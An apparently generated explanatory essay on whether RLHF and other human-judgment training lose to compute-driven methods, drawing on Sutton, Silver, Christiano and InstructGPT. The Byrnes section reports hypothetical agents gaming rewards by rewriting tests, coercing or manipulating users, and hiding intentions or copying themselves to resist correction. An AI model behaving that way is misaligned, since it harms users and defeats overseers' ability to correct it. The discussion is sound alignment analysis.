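# The Bitter-Lesson Argument Against Training Methods That Depend on Human Judgment

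## How human judgment enters the training of a language model

The "bitter lesson" is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit growing computation end up outdoing methods that build in human knowledge. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), named it in a short essay in March 2019. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since come to rely on people's opinions of the models' answers to train them. Some readers of Sutton conclude that such training must eventually lose to training that needs no human judge. Others reply that the human part costs little, that a model can take it over, or that it becomes more valuable as computation grows.

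### Sutton's claim

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, even though the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. If computing power were fixed, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it do better. Two methods seem to scale without limit: search, which means trying out many possibilities, such as chess moves, and learning, which means adjusting a system from data or experience. Sutton sees the same pattern in the history of several fields. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term and pleases them. In the long run, progress flattens and the built-in knowledge gets in the way.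 A breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. In 1997, a chess program based on deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while most computer-chess researchers were working on methods that used human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook systems designed around phonemes and the vocal tract.

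Sutton's essay does not mention human ratings. The losing methods in its examples relied on rules and features that researchers devised, whereas raters supply data from which a general learning method finds the pattern. Sutton also grants that using human knowledge need not conflict with using computation, though he thinks that in practice time spent on one is time taken from the other. Using the essay to judge human feedback therefore requires a further argument, which depends on what that feedback does in training.

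### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over text from the web, books and code and adjust its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of his course on training from human feedback that models often train on 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens. People wrote much of this text and developers choose what to filter out, but nobody grades what the model produces.

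The result, a base model, continues text. Lambert gives the example "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completed the sentence with George W. Bush and went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

OpenAI's InstructGPT became the standard example of how to train a language model to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, whom they screened partly for how well they spotted sensitive content. The contractors first wrote example answers, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, on these prompts and answers.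 This kind of fine-tuning works much like pretraining, in that it makes the next token of a given text more probable, but it uses a small, hand-picked set of texts.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which reports on an earlier OpenAI project to summarise Reddit posts, describes several weaknesses of imitation. Training a model to match human text does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, since both depart from the example. It also teaches the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) adds that imitation trains the model token by token to copy one specific response, while training on preferences works on whole responses and also marks some of them as worse.

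### The reward model

The alternative is to let the model write and have people say which of its answers is better. Having people judge every answer would be far too slow, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Working with simulated robots and Atari games, they instead collected a limited number of human comparisons, trained a second network, the reward model, to predict them, and used it to score everything else. Raters compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds over each pair, so a whole task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do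 a backflip, for which it is unclear how anyone would write a scoring formula.

To turn comparisons into scores, the reward model uses a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) for the score that the reward model gives to answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose A 73 per cent of the time. The prediction is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 88 per cent when the difference is 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

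Training uses the formula to adjust the reward model's scores to fit people's choices. For each preference label (the record that a person judged one output better than another), the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. In either case, the adjustment raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the other. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores. The labels are also relative, so if both answers are wrong, the rater still picks one and the reward model learns from that choice.

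For InstructGPT, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so each prompt produced a good deal of data.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In the last stage, the model being trained is called the policy, because it is in effect a rule for choosing outputs. It receives a prompt and writes a complete answer, called a rollout. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 rollouts on about 31,000 prompts, roughly eight per prompt, and no person had to label any of them. At one minute each, one person would have needed about 4,300 hours to read and score them all.

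The policy does not pursue the reward alone. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity that training maximises is

r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer and π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model, the one fine-tuned on demonstrations, gave to it. In words: score well, and pay for every departure from where you began. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, hence the name "KL penalty", and the number β sets the price. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02. Suppose the policy has made each of the 100 tokens in some answer 10 per cent more probable than before. The whole answer is then almost 14,000 times as probable, the logarithm of that ratio is about 9.5, and the penalty takes 0.19 off the score.

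*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) already used such a penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues use it both to discourage the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. A reward model is trained on only a small number of comparisons of a fairly narrow range of texts, and its scores may mean little far outside that range. Past some point, higher scores go with worse output, which researchers call overoptimisation.

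The whole procedure, from comparisons to reward model to policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. These contractors came from the group whose preferences had shaped the training, but a separate group that had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

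Developers have since changed the recipe considerably. Lambert writes that open models in 2024 mostly used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. From 2025, a growing share of the computation went to training on verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program computes by checking an answer or running a test. He writes that developers still use human preferences, but that this part of the field now moves more slowly and gets less attention.

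### Where people judge

Ratings are the most visible human contribution, but people shape the training signal in at least five ways. A single judgment affects much more of the signal in some of these ways than in others.

| What people do | What training does with it | How far one act reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outputs | Fits the reward model | One pair directly; every later rollout through the reward model |
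| Write demonstrations | Fine-tunes the model to imitate them | One prompt and its answer |
| Set tasks and answers | Draws prompts from them and, where a program can check the result, scores | Every attempt at that task |
| Write rubrics | Gives a grader the criteria for an answer | Every answer to that prompt |
| Write principles | Guides a model that revises or compares answers | Every revision or comparison the model makes |

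Stronger models now write most demonstrations, and write them better than most people could at scale, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, according to the online edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, apart from preference labels, the main use of human data today is producing prompts and problems at the edge of what models can do. Even when checking is fully automatic, someone or something must choose the problem and decide what counts as solving it.

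Rubrics extend the same idea to work that no program can mark, such as creative writing or scientific reasoning. According to the publisher Manning's summary of the technique, a language model scores each answer against criteria specific to the prompt. Principles are more general than these criteria. In Constitutional AI, an early large-scale method of this type, a model follows a short set of written principles to revise answers and produce the comparisons itself. This is one form of AI feedback, in which a model provides the ratings in place of a person.

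The ratings also depend on written guidance. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows their own preferences as well as the contractors', since they wrote the labelling instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They told the contractors, for example, to reward epistemic humility. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT generated an answer that said the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that the instruction led contractors to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned to favour them too.

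### Quantity and quality

Training can depend on human judgment in two ways, and arguments about the bitter lesson often run them together.

A training method can depend on the quantity of human judgment, which is slow to collect and costs money. The summarisation project released nearly 65,000 comparisons, and its training data took thousands of labeller hours. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeller because of the cost. Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as one of the smaller ones, and says that buyers must book people for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Old labels also lose some of their value, because preference data works best when it compares outputs of the model in training or a close relative. A reward model reduces the dependence on new labels because each label informs the scoring of a great many rollouts, but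 a new model may still need new ones.

Training can also depend on the *quality* of judgment, meaning whether people recognise the better answer when they see it. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Researchers on the summarisation project agreed among themselves at the same rate, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Many pairs of answers have no winner that everyone accepts. Collecting several labels per pair would average out much of the noise from random disagreement and lapses of attention, so this problem is partly one of quantity. But if raters share an error, such as preferring a confident wrong proof to a hesitant right one, another hundred thousand labels will only reinforce that preference in the reward model. Lambert lists several known biases of this sort, including preferences for long answers and for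 answers that flatter the reader's opinion.

Judging is usually easier than doing, so RLHF can train a model to write somewhat better than its raters could. In the summarisation project, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summary to the one written by the original poster in 61 per cent of comparisons. Part of that margin came from length, as the trained models wrote longer summaries, and the human summaries were by Reddit users rather than professional editors. Still, the raters' feedback improved the model beyond the human examples it had started from.

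How much easier it is to judge an output than to produce one depends on the task. Anyone who has read a Reddit post can tell a faithful summary of it from a bad one, but finding the gap in a long proof may take nearly as much skill as writing the proof. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. This rule is sensible, but it leaves the reward model with little direct evidence about those items. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to extend the method to tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output, and suggested training models to help people evaluate it.

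Sutton's history bears separately on a method's need for human hours and its dependence on the quality of human judgment. The falling price of computation threatens a method that needs more human hours every time the computation grows, because human hours do not get cheaper nearly as fast. It does not directly threaten a method that needs a fixed number of hours. Sutton's point that systems should be able to discover as people do, and not merely contain what people have discovered, applies to the dependence on quality. A policy rewarded only for answers its raters recognise as good might be limited in what it can discover, even if the ratings were free.

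## The case that methods relying on human judgment lose to compute

The argument against human judgment has two versions, one about the quantity of ratings and one about their quality. The best-known statement of the quality version is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), in which David Silver and Richard Sutton called for AI that learns mostly from the results of its own actions. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and worked on its Go programs, which supply much of the evidence for the argument.

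### The premises

The quantity version joins Sutton's claim about computation to a fact about human labour:

1. The cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available within a few years.
2. In the long run, the best methods are those that keep improving as computation grows.
3. Reinforcement learning uses extra computation by letting the policy make more attempts, and every attempt needs a score.
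4. Human time does not get cheaper at anything like the same rate, so the supply of ratings cannot keep up with the number of attempts.
5. Training that relies on human ratings therefore falls behind training in which computation also supplies the scores.

Sutton makes the argument's claims about computation, and Silver and Sutton make claims close to the rest. They write that progress needs a source of data that improves as the agent (the system that acts and learns) becomes stronger. They call this data experience. The agent generates it by interacting with its environment, and they expect there to be far more of it than human data. They also say that developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will, but they give no figures.

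Silver and Sutton's main argument concerns quality, and it would hold even if ratings cost nothing:

1. When people supply the reward, an expert typically looks at what the agent did and decides whether it was good, without waiting to see what comes of it. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement".
2. An agent that learns from such a reward learns to do what the expert approves of.
3. Experts undervalue some of the best strategies.
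4. The agent therefore cannot discover those strategies, and its performance runs into a ceiling.
5. A grounded reward, which measures the consequences of an action, favours a good strategy even if nobody saw its merit in advance.
6. To get far beyond existing human knowledge, agents therefore need grounded rewards.

A science agent looking for a stronger material, for example, might get its reward from measured tensile strength, and a language tutor from its pupil's exam results. Silver and Sutton use a thought experiment to illustrate the danger of doing without such measurements. An agent trained 5,000 years ago to reason as people did and match experts' answers might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things. An agent trained 1,000 years ago might have explained it by divine action, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. A larger panel of experts would not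 have helped in any of these periods, because the experts shared the mistake. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments.

### The precedent in Go

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, began by learning from people. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech account of the match, the program's first network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in strong players' games. AlphaGo then played millions of games against itself, and a second network learned from those games to estimate who was winning.

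AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee surprised the commentators, who agreed almost unanimously that no human would play it, Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. DeepMind's engineers later looked into the program and put the chance of a human choosing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He said afterwards that the move had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative.

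This almost directly illustrates the quality argument. If professional players had graded AlphaGo's moves one at a time, they would probably have marked this one down, and training would have made such moves rarer. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, so the professionals' opinion of the move did not matter. The story has limits as evidence, though. SMARTmania notes that the match produced two moves with odds of 1 in 10,000, and that a human played the other one. AlphaGo had also first trained on human games, yet it still found a move that hardly any human would have chosen.

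Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. DeepMind gave it only the rules, and it began by playing at random against itself. After about three days, according to Znews' *AI làm chao đảo bàn cờ vây*, it beat an older AlphaGo that had learned from human games 100–0. After 21 days it reached the level of AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had defeated 60 leading players online and beaten Ke Jie, the world champion, 3–0. After 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version. AlphaZero, a more general program that was also given only the rules, later surpassed all existing chess programs after four hours of training.

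The 100–0 score leaves little doubt that human games were no longer necessary in Go. It is weaker evidence that they were harmful, because DeepMind also changed the learning method, which Znews describes as an entirely new form of reinforcement learning. A bigger problem for an argument about ratings is that neither program learned from them. The human games served as demonstrations, and both programs also learned from who won, so the match compared two ways of starting out under the same reward. It is strong evidence against the view that a system must begin by imitating experts, but much weaker evidence about what happens when people's opinions are the reward.

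### What it would cost to rate AlphaProof's proofs

Mathematics provides a precedent closer to language models. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, produces formal proofs, which are precise enough for a program to check every step. Silver coordinated the project. Harris (2025) explains in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* that it treats formal mathematics as a game in which a correct proof earns the reward. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with around 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

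If people had done the proof checker's job, rating each generated proof once, the cost would have been the number of proofs times the hours per proof times the hourly pay. The times and pay rates below are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range.

| Assumed time per proof | Assumed pay per hour | Total hours | Working years of 2,000 hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $20 | 1.7 million | 830 | $33 million |
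| 5 minutes | $50 | 8.3 million | 4,200 | $420 million |
| 30 minutes | $100 | 50 million | 25,000 | $5 billion |

One minute is long enough only for a trivial proof, so the first row is a lower bound. A large company could afford the ratings in the second row if it could find 4,200 people able and willing to read formal proofs for a year. But if the next system made ten times as many attempts, the ratings would cost ten times as much, while the computation behind each attempt would have become cheaper. People would also be less reliable than the checker, since they miss gaps in proofs when they are tired.

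RLHF, however, needs people to rate only a sample, because the reward model scores the rest. Rating one proof in every thousand would take 100,000 ratings and cost about $420,000 on the assumptions in the second row. That is less than the rating contract Lambert described as one of the smaller ones. The quantity argument is therefore very strong against a method that needs a person for each attempt, but much weaker against one that needs only a sample. To make the case against RLHF, supporters of the argument have to show that a sample is not enough, or that the reward model needs new ratings increasingly often as training goes on.

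### Karpathy's "vibe check"

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model in RLHF "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He said it gives high scores to the kinds of answers that raters tend to like, whereas the aim is to solve the user's problem. He added that developers cannot run RLHF for very long, because the policy soon learns to produce answers that game the reward model.

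This is the overoptimisation problem, though Karpathy's remark includes no measurement of how soon it begins. If he is right, extra computation eventually goes into exploiting the reward model's errors. The rule for winning at Go has no such errors to exploit, because a program that wins more often is better at the game.

Karpathy's explanation of why developers used reward models anyway is less helpful to Silver and Sutton. He argues that open-ended tasks have no equivalent of winning the game, and asks how anyone would objectively reward a summary of an article, an answer to a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, a joke or a translation of Java code into Python. He thought nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain, at scale. Training on automatic checks has grown a great deal since then, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning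 model from 2025, was an early example. But these checks still do not cover tasks such as joke-writing, where a program cannot verify the result as it can with a sum.

### Two companies founded on the argument

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, have since started companies to act on its argument. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first round of venture funding in Europe to date (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). It aims to reach superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, through reinforcement learning.

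Silver said in a statement published by NVIDIA, when it announced a partnership with the company, that researchers have largely solved the "easier problem" of AI, which is building systems that know what people already know. The "harder problem" is building systems that discover new knowledge. He has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a remarkable shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable source without limits, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. Sequoia Capital, one of the investors, promises in its announcement *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* a system that uses no pretraining or imitation and learns from the consequences of its actions in "a world built to teach it". Such a system would do without human text as well as human ratings.

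Sutton founded Oak Lab in the summer of 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports his argument that generative AI is good at imitation but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. Oak Lab wants to build agents that keep learning while in use. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that the lab's long-term target is a trillion-parameter agent that would run on 20 watts of power.

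The founders seem to differ over where the experience should come from. Sutton and Javed hold what they call the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it as the view that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If Ineffable's purpose-built world is a simulator, it can supply experience as easily as a Go board, but people have to design it and decide what it rewards. The real world doesn't need a designer, but its events can't be sped up.

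Investment in Ineffable is not evidence that the argument is right, since some investors have been open about backing Silver himself. The head of ventures at Sovereign AI, a British government fund that invested in Ineffable, said that very few founders could credibly attempt such a system and that Silver was one of them.

### What people want and how to get it

Every failed method in Sutton's essay contained somebody's idea of how to solve a problem. Early vision researchers, for example, wrote programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Sutton advises researchers to stop building in "how we think we think" and to build in only general methods that can find good solutions on their own.

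A preference label can show what a person wants without containing any idea of how to achieve it. In Christiano and colleagues' work, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing its attempts, and never explained how to move its joints.

The Go programs needed this kind of information too. Go has fixed rules and, as Dean puts it, "a single reward at the end". People had decided long before that the player who surrounds more territory wins, and DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero that rule along with the others. The program could learn from self-play which moves led to more territory, but not that territory was the goal. AlphaProof similarly relied on people for its formal language and for the conditions under which a proof counts as correct. Both systems went beyond human knowledge of how to reach a goal that people had set. On this reading, the Go results show that people need to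 supply their judgment only once when the goal is easy to write down, rather than that human judgment loses to computation.

The difficulty is that ratings usually mix the two kinds of information. A rater who prefers the politer of two correct answers is telling the system what she wants. A doctor who prefers one treatment plan to another is mostly predicting which plan will work, and such predictions are exactly the sort of expert knowledge that Sutton expects to become a hindrance. As a simplification, the rating of an action a is

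rating(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is how likely the rater thinks each outcome is if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is how much the rater wants that outcome. A grounded reward keeps U but waits to see which outcome occurs, so the rater's predictions drop out.

Suppose a recovery counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Doctors correctly believe that a familiar treatment works for 60 per cent of patients, but they believe a new one works for 40 per cent when it really works for 80 per cent. They therefore rate the treatments 0.6 and 0.4, and an agent trained on those ratings recommends the worse one. Asking a thousand more doctors with the same beliefs would not change the ratings. An agent rewarded for actual recoveries would average 0.6 with the familiar treatment and 0.8 with the new one, so it would learn to prefer the new one. The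 doctors' wish for patients to recover defines the reward in both cases.

So the quality argument holds where raters are predicting, provided they share the same errors. In all of Silver and Sutton's examples of prejudgement, an expert predicts how well health advice, a style of teaching or a proposed experiment will work before anyone has tried it. The argument is weaker where raters are reporting what they want. Someone who has just read a joke knows whether it amused her, and no later event will show that she was wrong. But a contractor paid to rate jokes for strangers is still predicting what other people will find funny.

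Silver and Sutton accept that human reports of this kind can be grounded. In one of their examples, an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging, but a person who eats the cake and says whether it tasted good is supplying a grounded reward. Both verdicts are human judgments, so Silver and Sutton are objecting to judging too early. Popular discussion frames the argument as human feedback against computation, which makes it sound broader than it is.

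They also overstate the ceiling in places. In one passage they say that relying on prejudgement "usually" creates a ceiling that puts strategies raters undervalue out of reach. Elsewhere they say without qualification that agents trained this way cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. The summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues count against the unqualified version, because raters' feedback improved a model beyond its human examples. The limit is what raters can recognise as good, which may be well above what they can produce.

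The distinction between goals and methods does not affect the quantity premises about computation, or the premise that human time stays expensive. But these premises do not support a general preference for grounded rewards, because many grounded rewards, like human judgments, do not become easier to obtain with more computation. For example, showing by the usual statistical standards that a treatment with an 80 per cent recovery rate beats one with 60 per cent takes roughly 80 patients on each, and faster chips do not shorten the time patients take to recover.

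Physicists raised this point with Silver at a panel discussion in Heidelberg in September 2025. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist, said that reinforcement learning should work well when experiments are fast and practically free, as in Go, but that experiments on real physical systems always take time and money. His colleague Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, in Harris's account, gave the example of the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider. An agent could in principle learn to control them by trial and error, but one bad error would send the protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that the method belongs in areas where mistakes are small enough to learn from. Silver and Sutton likewise acknowledge in their paper that a new drug would still need real-world trials, and they count the delay as a possible safety benefit because it may slow AI self-improvement.

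Computation therefore gives a decisive advantage to training whose scores are both correct and take little compute to produce, as in board games and formal proofs. Two of Karpathy's four examples allow automatic checks. Running tests on the Python code would catch many bad translations from Java, and a program can check whether the software installs. A person still has to judge the joke and the summary.

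### A reward function that users correct

Someone or something has to choose which signals in its environment an agent learns from. Silver and Sutton list dozens of candidates, including profit, exam results, hunger, energy consumption and "likes". They concede that pursuing only one of these does not seem like a way to build a general-purpose assistant that reliably does what its users want. They sketch one possible answer, a reward function that changes with the user's goal.

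In the sketch, a neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and if she wants to learn Spanish, it might use Spanish exam results. The user also occasionally reports how satisfied she is, and this feedback adjusts the network.

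Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels. For the fitness example, one could write the reward as

r = w₁ · heart health + w₂ · sleep + w₃ · steps,

where the weights w determine how much each signal counts. On the lower level, the agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most r, using a continuous supply of measurements. On the upper level, the user's occasional feedback changes the weights so that the resulting behaviour satisfies her more. If the agent nags her into walking until her knees hurt and she complains, w₃ goes down. Silver and Sutton conclude that a small amount of human data may in this way support a large amount of autonomous learning.

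The design Silver and Sutton sketch resembles RLHF, since a limited amount of human feedback again trains a network that does the scoring. But their network can take measured results into account, and the feedback comes from someone who has experienced those results. Both changes reduce the role of prediction, though human judgment still determines what the agent should try to achieve. Two of the people most sceptical of human feedback have thus proposed a design that depends on it, in smaller amounts and at a later stage.

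### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who has worked for years on how to give reinforcement-learning agents safe motives, accepts much of Silver and Sutton's forecast, including that powerful future systems will learn mainly from experience. But he argues that their reward function would not solve the alignment problem, which is making such a system want what its users want, and that nobody else has a reward function that would.

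Byrnes starts with specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designer did not intend. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by going round in circles instead of racing. An agent rewarded for code that passes its tests can replace the tests with ones that always pass. In the fitness example, the worry is that a capable enough agent could raise the user's step count most effectively by forcing her to exercise, which would score well on the signals however much she hated it.

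Silver and Sutton's second level is supposed to deal with such cases, since an unhappy user would change the weights. Byrnes answers that if every combination of signals leads a powerful agent to dangerous behaviour, a clever procedure for switching between them does not help. He adds that if the user's satisfaction is the ultimate reward, the agent can increase it by manipulating or threatening the user, or by interfering with how the system records it.

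He accepts that correction works at present. When developers notice that an agent has found a loophole, they change the reward and train again. He expects this to keep working for quite a while, but predicts that it will fail once an agent plans well enough to anticipate correction. Such an agent would see a programmer who intends to change its goals as an obstacle like any other, and might hide its intentions or copy itself somewhere out of reach.

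Byrnes also thinks that experience with chatbots makes people too confident that agents trained entirely by reward will be safe. A language model learns most of its habits, including ordinary decency, from human text, and RLHF changes them comparatively little. An agent that learns everything from reward doesn't start with those habits. If he is right, training without pretraining and imitation would remove a source of safety along with a source of human error.

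Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this criticism. They accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that systems which do not think in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they argue that an adjustable reward is safer than a fixed one. If an agent is told to make paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward long before it turns the whole planet into paperclips. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, and they admit that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. An adjustable reward helps when people can still correct a badly chosen goal, but it does not address Byrnes's worry about an agent that prevents the correction.

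A reader of Byrnes's critique argued instead that developers may have to solve specification gaming to build extremely capable systems at all. Customers have little use for an agent that cheats on its tests, so commercial pressure would produce the tools that safety requires. Byrnes agrees that companies will fix the cheating they can see, but he doubts that those fixes would carry over to an agent that can conceal its cheating.

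The evidence is inconclusive. Specification gaming is well documented in existing systems, but Byrnes is extrapolating to systems much more capable than those he was writing about when he describes an agent that deliberately resists correction to protect its reward. Silver and Sutton have not tested their two-level design on such a system either. Byrnes believes that a safe reward function probably exists, and criticizes them for treating the search for it as a detail.

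Silver and Sutton count it as a major gain if agents find effective strategies that people do not understand. Byrnes also points out that another group at Google DeepMind, working on a training method called MONA, tries to prevent this. He considers MONA too restrictive, because he expects really powerful AI to need long-term goals of its own. But the ceiling set by human judgment can also prevent harm, since a rater who rejects every plan she cannot follow will reject some harmful plans along with some brilliant ones. An agent rewarded only for measured results does not need her approval for its plans.

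## The reply that preference data is a small, fixed cost

The quantity argument against human ratings assumes that the number of ratings must rise with the number of attempts the policy makes. One reply, made several years before ChatGPT, is that this assumption is false because the reward model does the scoring. When computation becomes cheaper, the policy can make more attempts without anyone hiring more raters. The second part of the reply is that learning a reward from people is itself a general learning method, so it should improve along with the rest of machine learning, unlike the hand-built systems in Sutton's history.

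### Spreading the cost of a label

Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, describes the problem that reward models are meant to solve in his Arbital essay *Efficient feedback*. In image classification, a team can label pictures once and use them to train any number of models. Feedback on a model's own output is harder to reuse. Christiano's example is a system that answers questions. If people write sample answers, every later system can learn from them, but with the usual weaknesses of imitation. If people score the system's own answers, the scores apply only to that system, because the next one will give different answers.

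His first suggestion is in effect a reward model that keeps learning alongside the system it scores. He called this very straightforward in principle but suspected that making it work well would be challenging. He saw an advantage in comparisons over absolute scores, because people can compare two answers at any level of quality, while a scoring scale would need continual adjustment as the system improved. He also suggested asking people only about the most informative cases, which is known as active learning.

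Spreading a one-off cost over many uses is called amortisation. Suppose a developer spends $250,000 on 50,000 preference labels at $5 each. The labels cost 25 cents per rollout if the reward model scores a million rollouts, and a quarter of a cent if it scores 100 million. Paying people $5 to judge each of 100 million rollouts would cost $500 million. The saving is real only if the reward model gives sensible scores to answers that nobody has rated.

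### Using whatever learner is best

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They separate learning what to achieve, which is done by the reward model, from learning how to achieve it, which is done by reinforcement learning. The user evaluates outcomes and does not have to work out which of the agent's actions produced them. One advantage they list is that a developer can later use a more capable agent in the same set-up.

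Christiano (2017), in the slides for the talk *Scalable AI control*, sketches a similar arrangement in a few lines of code. The code defines a "hopefully aligned agent" that learns from an expert, and its first line imports the reinforcement-learning algorithm from a module named "capabilities". Progress in reinforcement learning would improve both that module and the aligned agent that uses it.

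Better learners can help the reward model too. For language models, developers commonly build the reward model from a pretrained model, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. The reward model therefore starts with whatever pretraining taught it about qualities such as politeness and sound reasoning, and the labels mainly have to show how much people care about each. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that if agents have to learn concepts such as fairness and cooperation to be effective in the world, telling them what people want could take much less effort than teaching those concepts from scratch. They also warned that a system that does not generalise as people do may solve tasks in surprising or undesirable ways, and that even many labels may not prevent this.

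These researchers had a standard for how much human feedback may cost. Christiano's slides compare a "benchmark" AI with an aligned version of it. The aligned version should be nearly as efficient and stay so as the ingredients of both improve. If it isn't, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems will gain influence. Leike and colleagues likewise want training an aligned agent to have no drawbacks in cost or performance compared with other training methods.

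In an Arbital essay also called *Scalable AI control*, Christiano says roughly how much extra work he would accept. He would accept a technique that made future AI systems 1 per cent harder to deploy, or one that took a constant amount of work to apply to each new problem. He would not be satisfied with a technique whose extra work was large compared with the total amount of AI research, or one that relied on future researchers having insights that nobody has had yet.

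This standard has much in common with Sutton's reasoning. A self-driving car trained to copy a human driver is one of Christiano's examples of a method that fails the standard. People take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so the car will learn to wait too, however good its learning algorithm is. As AI improves, this car will fall behind cars that learn from a goal, such as getting to the destination quickly without crashing. Both men would therefore expect pure imitation to lose. Christiano hoped that learning from people's judgments would not have the same defect.

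### The evidence up to 2023

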